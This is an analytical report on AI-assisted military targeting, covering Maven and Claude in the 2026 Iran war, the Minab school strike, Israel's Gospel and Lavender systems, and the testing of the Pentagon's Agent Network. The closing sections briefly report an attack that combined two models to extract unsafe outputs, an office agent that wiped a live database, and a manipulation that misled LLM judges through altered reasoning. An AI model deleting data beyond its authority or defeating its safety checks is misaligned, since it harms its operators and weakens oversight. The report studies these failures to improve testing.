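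The paper's biggest omission is the error rate, which it doesn't give for either cell. If both cells processed 100 targets a day, but the old one got one wrong and the new one got five wrong, they would still look equal on speed and volume. The paper also compares an exercise with practice targets to a war with civilians and an enemy trying to hide. It counts only the people in each cell, so the 20 people counted in the new cell don't include engineers at the companies, at least 21 of them, that helped develop the software. The 2003 cell presumably had outside help too, but nobody has published a count that treats both cells alike.

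The saving in labour is still probably large. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that before such tools his colleagues spent about 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Software that gathered all the data would have cut the cell to 60. The reduction to 20 means that people also did two-thirds less analysis, unless they became much quicker at it. This is only a rough guide, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell, but it suggests that the software took over some of the judgement as well as gathering the data.

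Public figures on Maven's accuracy are scarce and old. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while the Corps's human analysts managed 84 per cent. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats the 60 per cent figure. If these are shares of objects found, and Maven and the analysts miss objects independently of each other, an analyst who examines every image with Maven's help would find about 94 per cent, while one who looks only inside the yellow boxes would find at most 60 per cent. The software may have improved a good deal since, as CSIS believes, but the tests also measured only how well objects in images were identified, not whether a target list was right.

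Army leaders have set firing units a more ambitious goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in a cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven spread quickly despite these gaps. It had about 20,000 users by May 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. CSIS estimates 80,000 users, but that figure relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. On a plain reading, the Pentagon's AI test manual applies to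 Maven's image recognition but not to its language model.

### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, ran the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry trace the three figures now circulating for the pace of targeting to three different sources.

| Figure | Source | Caution |
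|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | The Washington Post, 4 March 2026 | Includes targets that software may not have proposed |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data reported by Breaking Defense in May 2026 | Strikes and targets are different units |
| 5,000 targets in one day | Manson's book *Project Maven* | One such day would equal 38 per cent of the campaign's strikes |

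Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise the roughly 1,000 targets. The Post seems to have reported a smaller role for the software. According to Livingstone's account of the report, the software generated hundreds of coordinates, while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Other targets may have come from plans that staffs had drawn up over the years.

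The 5,000 figure looks more like a claim about capacity than a count from this war. The campaign averaged about 342 strikes a day. Manson also quotes an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Together, these speedups would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000, which may be where the figure comes from.

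Claims about the improvement on earlier wars are also hard to reconcile. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. These comparisons imply earlier rates of 100 and nearly 500 targets a day, so they may use different baselines. Neither comparison includes errors.

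Public accounts describe Claude's part in the war only in outline. Anthropic's models have powered Maven's language features, and *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes an NBC News report that the Palantir software used to identify targets in Iran relied partly on Claude. The public accounts don't show how often Claude summarised reports about a site or how often it did the different job of ranking sites for attack, and they give no error rate for it. The Pentagon was meanwhile in a contract dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, so a different model may do this work in future.

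Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote on X on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. He added in the post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds.

Cooper's statement covers who has authority, but not which officers decide, what information they see or how long they have. A day after his post, 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at what point people review the output of any AI, according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) and Common Dreams. Their question is more useful because Cooper's statement would be true even if a person made the final decision in ten seconds.

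### How much time a reviewer might have had

Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by the number of targets shows how that number limits the time for each. The staffing levels in this table are assumptions because CENTCOM's real ones are not public.

| Targets in 24 hours | One reviewer at a time | Ten reviewers always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 342, the campaign's average number of strikes | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
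| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Fourteen minutes is enough to open a recent satellite image and look for signs of civilians, but probably not to find out who has used a building over the past ten years. In 17 seconds, a reviewer could do little more than read the target's name and location.

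The real time may have been much longer, because planners can prepare targets before a war starts. Suppose a proper check takes one person two hours. Checking 1,000 targets would need 84 reviewers on duty for a full day, but only 12 if the staff had a week. Strikes can therefore be fast on the first day and still be carefully reviewed, if staff did the review beforehand. The speed also makes that preparation more important, because forces had struck 1,000 targets before staff had much chance to learn from a mistake. In a slower campaign, a mistake on the first day could prompt them to recheck the rest of the list.

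### What is known about the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities put the total at 168 or more. President Trump at first suggested that another country was responsible. Weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, and the US has not disputed responsibility, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

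The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October, officials were calling the investigation nearly complete, and Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that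 deadline can't pass while the Pentagon calls the work unfinished. No release was publicly known by early November.

Most of what is public about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, which published their account on 18 September. Many outlets repeated Bloomberg's investigation without independently confirming it.

That week, a UN-backed fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires. The finding concerns the attack's legality, not which part of the targeting process failed.

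The other was a hearing in Washington on 16 September, before the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that outside witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission made no findings about Minab, so the hearing does not establish what role software played there.

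### Stale data, human error and software

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* give the fullest accounts of the strike's reported causes.

| Possible cause | What happened, as reported | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The targeting database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings were visible by 2018 | Satellite images for the changes, anonymous officials for the database | Who last confirmed the entry |
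| Human error | An analyst noted the changes in 2019 in a system with no link to the targeting database. Later reviews didn't correct the entry | Anonymous officials | Who approved the strike, what they saw and how long they took |
| Over-reliance on software | Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence | Anonymous officials | How many believed this, and why |
| Software fault | No public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself | Press accounts and Palantir's denial | Whether Maven or Claude proposed or ranked the school |

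The stale data is the best-supported cause of the strike, and it could have led to the strike without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps and databases. At Minab, the wrong entry survived the later reviews of the building even though they took place in peacetime, when analysts were presumably not rushing through 1,000 targets, so more time alone might not have prevented the strike on the school.

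But the speed and the staffing cuts probably removed some chances to catch the mistake. In earlier conflicts, a staff could take hours to prepare a proposed target list. Before the attack on Iran, people did much of that work in minutes with Maven, according to sources relayed by Zee News. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. This may be the most serious of the reported human failures, because those specialists look for civilian sites such as schools, while targeting officers look for reasons to believe that a building is military.

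The reported reliance on Maven is a clear example of an error of omission. Palantir replied, according to Hindustan Times, that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Both accounts could be true. If the software was never designed to check old records, it worked as designed, and staff who relied on it to do so had no check at all. The fault would then lie in how the military trained its staff and divided the work between them and the software, and a test of the software alone would not have found it.

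After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. They could help a great deal, but only if they catch more errors than staff start to miss by relying on them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are out of date and staff without the tools catch five. If the tools catch eight, two get through even if staff stop checking. If the tools catch four and staff stop checking, six get through, one more than without the tools.

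CENTCOM could measure this without waiting for another war. Testers could take 500 sites whose current use they know and restore the old military label on 20 that have since become schools, clinics or homes. They would leave the recent images where a staff would normally find them. Two groups of officers, one with the new tools and one without, would then prepare target lists at the pace of 28 February, and the testers would count how many of the 20 sites each group included.

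## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two data systems to help find targets. Gospel proposes buildings and other objects, while Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers who worked with Lavender told journalists that it was wrong about roughly one person in ten, and that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on each. The IDF denies that either system selects targets. Later reporting supports the officers' claim that some units checked very little, but the officers are still the only source for the error rate.

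### What the two systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines intercepted communications, satellite images and other data. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that soldiers used its image recognition to spot small changes in farmland that might mean Hamas had buried a rocket launcher, and that this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vetted each suggestion before a senior officer added it to the target bank, a store of sites ready to be struck. +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that the military once created 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 in a day.

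Images can't show whether a man belongs to Hamas, so Lavender has to infer it from other data. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses "positive unlabelled learning", a method that an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described in a 2023 presentation. Developers give the software data on people the military already considers militants, and it scores other people by how closely they resemble them. Reported signs include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Officers choose the score above which someone counts as a possible target.

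The method is harder to test because its training data contain no confirmed civilians, only people whose status nobody has decided. A high score for one of them could mean a hidden militant or a civilian with similar habits, and only a separate investigation can determine which. War also changes people's habits. Once hundreds of thousands of people have fled their homes, a new address or a borrowed phone is much weaker evidence that someone is a militant.

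### The officers' claims and the IDF's reply

The main claims about Lavender come from six unnamed intelligence officers interviewed in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers said, they no longer had to examine the underlying intelligence when Lavender marked someone as a suspected junior militant. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming that it was a man, and had "zero added value as a human".

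Not everyone who was marked was attacked. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported more than 22,000 targets of every kind by mid-December, far fewer than 37,000. The officers disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, about when the others said the automatic approvals began.

The IDF (2024, last updated 19 October 2026) calls Lavender a general-purpose database for cross-referencing existing intelligence. It says inclusion in the database is never enough to make someone a target. A trained analyst must examine the sources independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The same rules apply to Gospel's suggestions.

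The Washington Post and The New York Times each followed with a larger investigation in December 2024. The Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

| Question | Officers in +972 Magazine | IDF | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | A database, with no list of confirmed operatives | The Post's sources describe a score. Kingsley's describe a database of suspects' phones and addresses |
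| How many people did it mark? | Up to 37,000 | Denies that a kill list exists | No independent count |
| How often was it wrong? | About 10% of a sample | Gives no figure | No independent test |
| What did reviewers check? | Often only the target's sex | Analysts must verify every target | Practice varied, and some units treated a Lavender listing as confirmation |
| How many civilians could a strike endanger? | 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Assesses each strike individually | An order of 7 October allowed up to 20, and the military admits its rules changed |

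The descriptions of Lavender may be compatible if one program calculates the scores and the database stores them. In April 2024 the IDF also told the press that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist (The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). That is harder to accept, because in the 2023 presentation the Unit 8200 officer described ranking people and setting a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that his tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF has also become more modest about Gospel. In November 2023 it advertised the system as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace", but it now says that Gospel suggests where analysts should look.

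The IDF and the officers could both be partly right about the reviews, because the IDF describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. The military told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. But the Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders didn't distinguish between algorithmic and human findings, so those commanders would have struggled to know when to intervene.

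### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If 10 per cent of the people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake, 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. That total is a rough guide, even if the officers reported the sample correctly. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were listed by mistake, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent, or between about 2,600 and 5,200 people.

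The threshold also changed. One officer said that on days without enough targets they lowered the score required for an attack, and that the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold can't show the error rate at another. For example, if 5 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were marked in error, and 30 per cent of the next 17,000, about 16 per cent of the whole list would be wrong.

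The 10 per cent error figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They reportedly checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, whereas the IDF's own rules require a person to belong to an armed group or participate directly in hostilities to be a lawful target. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff counted such people as correct, the share of unlawful targets was higher than 10 per cent.

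The share of wrong marks also depends on how rare real members are in the population searched. The table uses a hypothetical tool that marks 90 per cent of real members and 0.3 per cent of everyone else, in a population of one million adults. The first row uses 30,000 members, roughly Israel's estimate for Hamas in Gaza.

| Real members | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
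|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 2,910 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,970 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,991 | 53% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows. Nearly everyone is a civilian in each, so the number of wrong marks barely changes, but there are fewer real members to find. An army that has already struck the members it knew about, or moves on to a district where few members live, should therefore expect a larger share of its new marks to be wrong.

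This also shows that a tool must wrongly mark far fewer than 10 per cent of civilians to keep errors to 10 per cent of its marks. If "90 per cent accurate" meant that the tool wrongly marked 10 per cent of civilians, it would mark 97,000 of them in the first row, and nearly four in five of its marks would be wrong. A claim that a classifier is 90 per cent accurate is therefore unclear unless it specifies what the percentage is a share of.

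### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

The check for sex made some sense. The officers said the army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so any woman the system marked was almost certainly an error. Listening to a voice on the phone takes a few seconds and would catch many cases in which a militant had given his phone to his wife.

Checking that the target is male wouldn't catch a phone given to a son or brother, which one officer called the most common kind of mistake. If 90 of 100 wrongly marked people are men, the check removes ten at most. The other 90 look like correct marks to a reviewer who has only a name, a score and a man's voice to go on. To find these errors, the reviewer would have to know why the score was high, whether the phone still belonged to the same person and whether he was still active in the group.

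The Post reports that an individual analyst could open the information behind a prediction, and that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. But at the start of the war, the military cut the number of human-derived sources needed to support a Lavender prediction from two to one, and sometimes soldiers used none. Suppose each source wrongly confirms one civilian in five and the sources are independent. Of 100 wrongly marked civilians, four would pass a check with two sources, 20 with one, and all 100 with none.

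One officer defended the quick approvals by saying that nobody has time in a war to investigate every junior militant. The Post describes a target centre with about 300 soldiers. If 300 people divided up the 37,000 names, checking each name for an hour would take them about 15 eight-hour shifts, while checking each for 20 seconds would take 41 minutes. The work would have taken longer in practice, because the same people also had to vet Gospel's suggestions and not all of the staff were analysts. Still, properly checking most of the list would probably have taken weeks, and the military could have started with the people it meant to strike first.

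A stronger defence came from a senior officer, who said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger could well distort a reviewer's judgement, and nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender. But even if the software made fewer mistakes per target, it could still have made more in total, because it proposed far more targets. An analyst who is wrong about 20 per cent of 50 people makes ten mistakes, while a tool that is wrong about 10 per cent of 37,000 makes 3,700.

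The sample of several hundred was a real test of the software, and more than many armed forces have published for their own systems. But the military then used the result to justify dropping the human check that had produced it, which left officers little chance of noticing if the accuracy fell.

### How rules on civilian harm shape the results

A strike on a correctly identified target can still kill the people who live with the target. According to Kingsley, the order of 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians per strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. The Israeli military said that its conduct remained lawful and that the war was unprecedented, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the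 tunnels, and militants who hide among civilians. From November 2023, the military halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

When an army strikes people in their homes, the limit on civilian harm can easily matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army attacks 1,000 marked people at home, 100 of them wrongly marked, and each strike also kills five civilians. The strikes would kill 5,100 civilians, including the 100 wrongly marked. Perfect software would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 600 people, or 12 per cent. A rule that reduced the average from five civilians to one would have saved 4,000, or 78 per cent, with the same faulty software. The software still makes a permissive limit more dangerous because it gives officers more targets to strike under that limit.

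The limit also works only if officers know who is in the building. The IDF says it uses all reasonably available information to determine this. Kingsley reports that intelligence officers routinely used a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. If a quarter of a sector's residents seemed to remain, officers assumed the same for each building, so a block with 40 pre-war residents would count as holding ten. If families sheltering there had raised the number to 30, a strike that seemed well within a limit of 20 would exceed it. American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis about the model. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead afterwards, which made it almost impossible to measure the model's errors.

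### What a reasonable commander would have done

Human Rights Watch doesn't consider Gospel and Lavender autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides on and carries out each attack, and it doesn't address the question of a weapons review. Its legal argument concerns how the military used the tools. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, require all feasible precautions, and presume that a person is a civilian. If the military acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result, that would violate those laws and could amount to a war crime. The finding is conditional because the organisation could not document when the military used the tools or what other intelligence it had.

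The IDF answers that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets whatever their rank, and that the legality of a commander's decision depends on the information available before the strike, not on the outcome. The second point is broadly the accepted test. In its 2003 judgment in the Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The Galić test concerns proportionality, but lawyers judge mistakes about a target's identity in a similar way.

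The test protects a commander who relied on two independent sources that both turned out to be wrong. It offers much less protection to one who knew that a tenth of the marks were mistaken, had hours to act because the target was asleep at home, and didn't ask anyone to open the file. Evidence one click away is surely "available", and it is hard to call not opening the file reasonable use of that evidence. The same commander might have had no time for a further check if the target had been a rocket crew about to fire.

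The law sets no required percentage of certainty, and Kingsley notes that it is vague about what counts as a feasible precaution or excessive civilian harm. A rule that forbade any strike with a 10 per cent chance of mistaken identity might also rule out many strikes based on human intelligence alone. The hardest case is a commander whose staff never told him that a recommendation came from an algorithm. He may have acted reasonably on the information he had. If so, the fault lies with whoever designed the reports and dropped the checks, and a test focused on one commander's decision can easily miss those people.

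*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. The IDF could settle much of the dispute with its own records, if it kept them. Investigators would need a random sample of strikes on people marked by Lavender and, for each strike, the person's score and the threshold that day, the sources the analyst opened, how long the analyst spent, and what the commander saw before approving it.

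## Agent Network and the testing of systems that act in many steps

Lavender gives each person a score, and investigators can check a sample of scores against other evidence. Software agents are harder to test because they take many steps before an officer sees a result, and each step builds on earlier ones. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which uses such agents for battle management and targeting. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously but has published no results. Established methods probably can't show that such a system is reliable in general, but they could support narrower claims.

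### What Agent Network does

The Department of War's January strategy (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects". One was to develop agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration with users. The department launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before that deadline.

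The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The technology comes from Palantir and from Lumbra, a company whose software coordinates AI systems. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the project aims to build agents into command systems such as Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and "predictive targeting" as the first uses, with people in supervisory roles.

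Agent Network's agents influence what the commander knows, although the department says that the programme "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Richard and colleagues argue that an agent takes over part of the decision when it chooses which sources to search, because a commander can reason only about the information they receive. At Minab, an analyst had reportedly recorded changes at the school in a system that was not linked to the targeting database. An agent might have found the conflict by searching both systems, which is a good argument for the programme, but it would have repeated the mistake within seconds if it had searched only the targeting database.

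### What the Pentagon promised and what it has published

In the announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding but described no tests. Stanley (2026), who heads CDAO, had told Congress about the project six weeks earlier in *Written Statement for the Record*, but he gave no test data on Agent Network either. A test plan or results may exist on classified networks, but none was publicly known by mid-November.

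On 13 November the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes continue unchanged. Stanley said at the time that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". Published test results could have supported this claim.

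The January strategy gives some reason to doubt the promise. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate, and requires monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy their software. The Pentagon's AI test manual excludes generative AI, so it probably doesn't cover agents built on language models.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an intelligence security official from outside the programme, who called it a major challenge to track how every agent performs. The official meant agents across the whole department, including those that staff build for themselves on GenAI.mil. Presumably far fewer agents help commanders choose targets, so the department could test those first.

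### The assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that links the two. The brigade at the river might use an agent to watch its intelligence feeds during the crossing.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will alert the staff within five minutes to at least 95 per cent of enemy units that approach the bridge |
| Evidence | In 400 simulated approaches, it gave a timely alert in 392, or 98 per cent |
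| Argument | The simulated approaches resemble real ones, and the agent at the river has the same model, data sources and memory as the agent in the test |

The evidence is compatible with a true rate of about 96 to 99 per cent, so it supports the claim if the argument holds. But over the three weeks after the test, the agent stores its own notes, and engineers then connect a new drone feed. The paperwork is complete and the result is still accurate for the version tested, but the agent at the river has changed since then.

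Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part of an assurance case for agents. Running more trials will improve the evidence without fixing the argument.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test, and identified eight assumptions in four groups.

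| Group | What the tests assume |
|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Testers can describe in advance what it may do, what information it will receive and what it connects to |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are comparable, results stay valid until someone changes the system, and its goal stays fixed |
| It can be understood from its parts | Tests of the components predict how the whole will behave |
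| It can be supervised | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it |

The scenario for specification is an agent that reassigns units as a battle develops. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers can't try every case, so they normally sort cases into classes and test a few from each. If they put both proposals in a class called "reassign one unit", they might approve the dangerous one after testing only the harmless one.

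A careful tester could add a class for units that protect other units. But if 40 units can each move to any of 30 other tasks, there are 1,200 possible single moves and about 700,000 pairs, and a pair can be dangerous even if each move is safe on its own. The agent also chooses its own inputs. If it uses different sensors in a storm, a tester who compares its performance in storms and clear weather can't tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors made the difference.

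For stability, the study describes an agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. If the agent infers from a radar contact's speed at two in the morning that the contact is a fishing boat, the officer who takes over at four inherits that label alongside sensor observations, with nothing to distinguish them. Later inferences may build on the label. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. Clearing the memory at each handover would restore the tested version, but the navy wanted the agent partly for its memory.

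An agent's goals can also drift. An agent that coordinates several headquarters may move a bridge up its list of priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the new list looks the same in both cases. Advice from a single model already varies from run to run, and in an agent a small early difference can alter every later step.

Testing each agent separately would not reveal conflicts between their plans. For example, a planning agent assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents and combines their answers. Each answer can be sound on its own, but the supply plan might assume that the brigade crosses at noon while the strike plan assumes dawn. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they coordinated their plans, but the planning agent now does that coordination.

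Combining models can also remove protections. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment tested a deliberate attack and did not involve a military system, but it is still a strong reason to test the whole system.

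Supervising the unit-reassignment agent gets harder as it gets faster. An officer has two minutes to review each proposal at 30 an hour, but only 30 seconds at 120. The software sets that pace and sends the most proposals when the battle is moving fastest. The officer also has to anticipate what the agent will do next, which is difficult if its memory and priorities keep changing.

### How errors add up

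An agent might need ten steps, such as finding a report, reading a location and calculating a route, to produce an option. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. With 30 steps it would be about 55 per cent. To get all ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

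Errors in a real agent are rarely independent. If each step of a ten-step task goes wrong in two of 100 runs, there are 20 errors in total. An old map might cause all 20 in the same two runs, leaving 98 runs without errors, but if each error falls in a different run, only 80 runs have none. The share of runs without errors can therefore be anywhere from 80 to 98 per cent.

Errors are likely to cluster because a wrong location at step two can spoil the route at step six. With clustering, more than 82 in 100 runs are flawless, but the flawed runs contain more errors. Testers who check each step separately, always with correct inputs, will miss this. Multiplying their results may give a fair estimate of how often a run is flawless, but they will underestimate how badly the other runs go wrong.

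Correcting errors along the way also changes the chance that all ten steps are right. If a check after every step finds and fixes half the errors, each step is right 99 per cent of the time and all ten are right about 90 per cent of the time. But if the same check also spoils one correct step in 100, the chance that all ten are right falls back to 82 per cent. Tests of agents that check their own work therefore need to measure how often the agents make a correct step wrong.

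Some steps are also much harder than others. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues in Defense One that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so it can't be relied on for tasks that need more. His argument is weaker if the agent passes a hard calculation to ordinary route-planning software. But the model still has to choose the right tool and enter the right figures, and it can get either wrong.

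The 82 per cent is the share of runs without any error. This differs from the share of good recommendations because many errors do not change the plan.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues don't think the documented methods can support a broad claim about how an agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims for the first three groups of assumptions, but the methods for most of these claims are still immature.

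| Claim | One way to gather evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent has a defined role and setting | Draw test cases from a written description of both |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Review every step as well as the result |
| Software checks serious actions against rules first | Try to make the agent break a rule |
| Real changes in behaviour stand out from random variation | Repeat a task many times from the same starting memory |
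| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay a run with one item of memory altered |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Correct one fact and search for surviving copies |
| Testers can explain why the assembled system behaves differently from its parts | Vary how the agents are connected |
| Testers can observe what agents tell one another | Distort messages and measure the effect |
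| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Plant a fault in one agent and follow it |
| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in the group | Monitor how the agents coordinate over time |

Limiting the mission is the simplest remedy. A brigade could approve its agent only for watching the approaches to one bridge, with three named data sources. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers state the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle and test within those limits. Such limits are harder to apply in war because an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out, for instance by jamming one of the three sources. As with intelligence summaries, testers should check whether the agent reports that it has lost a source.

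Checks before consequential actions run when the agent's output becomes a command to other software. One rule might block any order that moves a screening unit within two hours of an attack unless the commander approves it. This would stop the dangerous reassignment, including versions no tester thought of. Such rules could also reduce the officer's load. If only five of 120 proposals an hour trigger a rule, the officer has 12 minutes to review each instead of 30 seconds.

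Office agents need such rules too. Illia Pashkov, founder of the technology company SINT Labs, told Defense One about a company whose agent wiped a live database. A rule that required approval for every deletion would probably have prevented it. But software can only enforce rules that somebody has stated precisely. A ban on deleting records is easy to check, but an instruction to protect the main attack requires the judgement that the brigade hoped to get from the agent.

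Reviewing every step is laborious, so testers may use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues warn that the judge must also be tested. They cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence that reasoning might get the judge to approve a bad plan.

### Monitoring agents in service

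An agent that changes as it works needs testing both before and after release. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved version and regularly giving it a sample of the working agent's inputs. If the frozen copy labels a radar contact "unknown" and the working agent labels it "fishing boat", somebody should find out why. The working agent may have received a report that settles the question, or it may be repeating its own guess. Telling these apart would require a record of where each stored item came from, which developers rarely keep.

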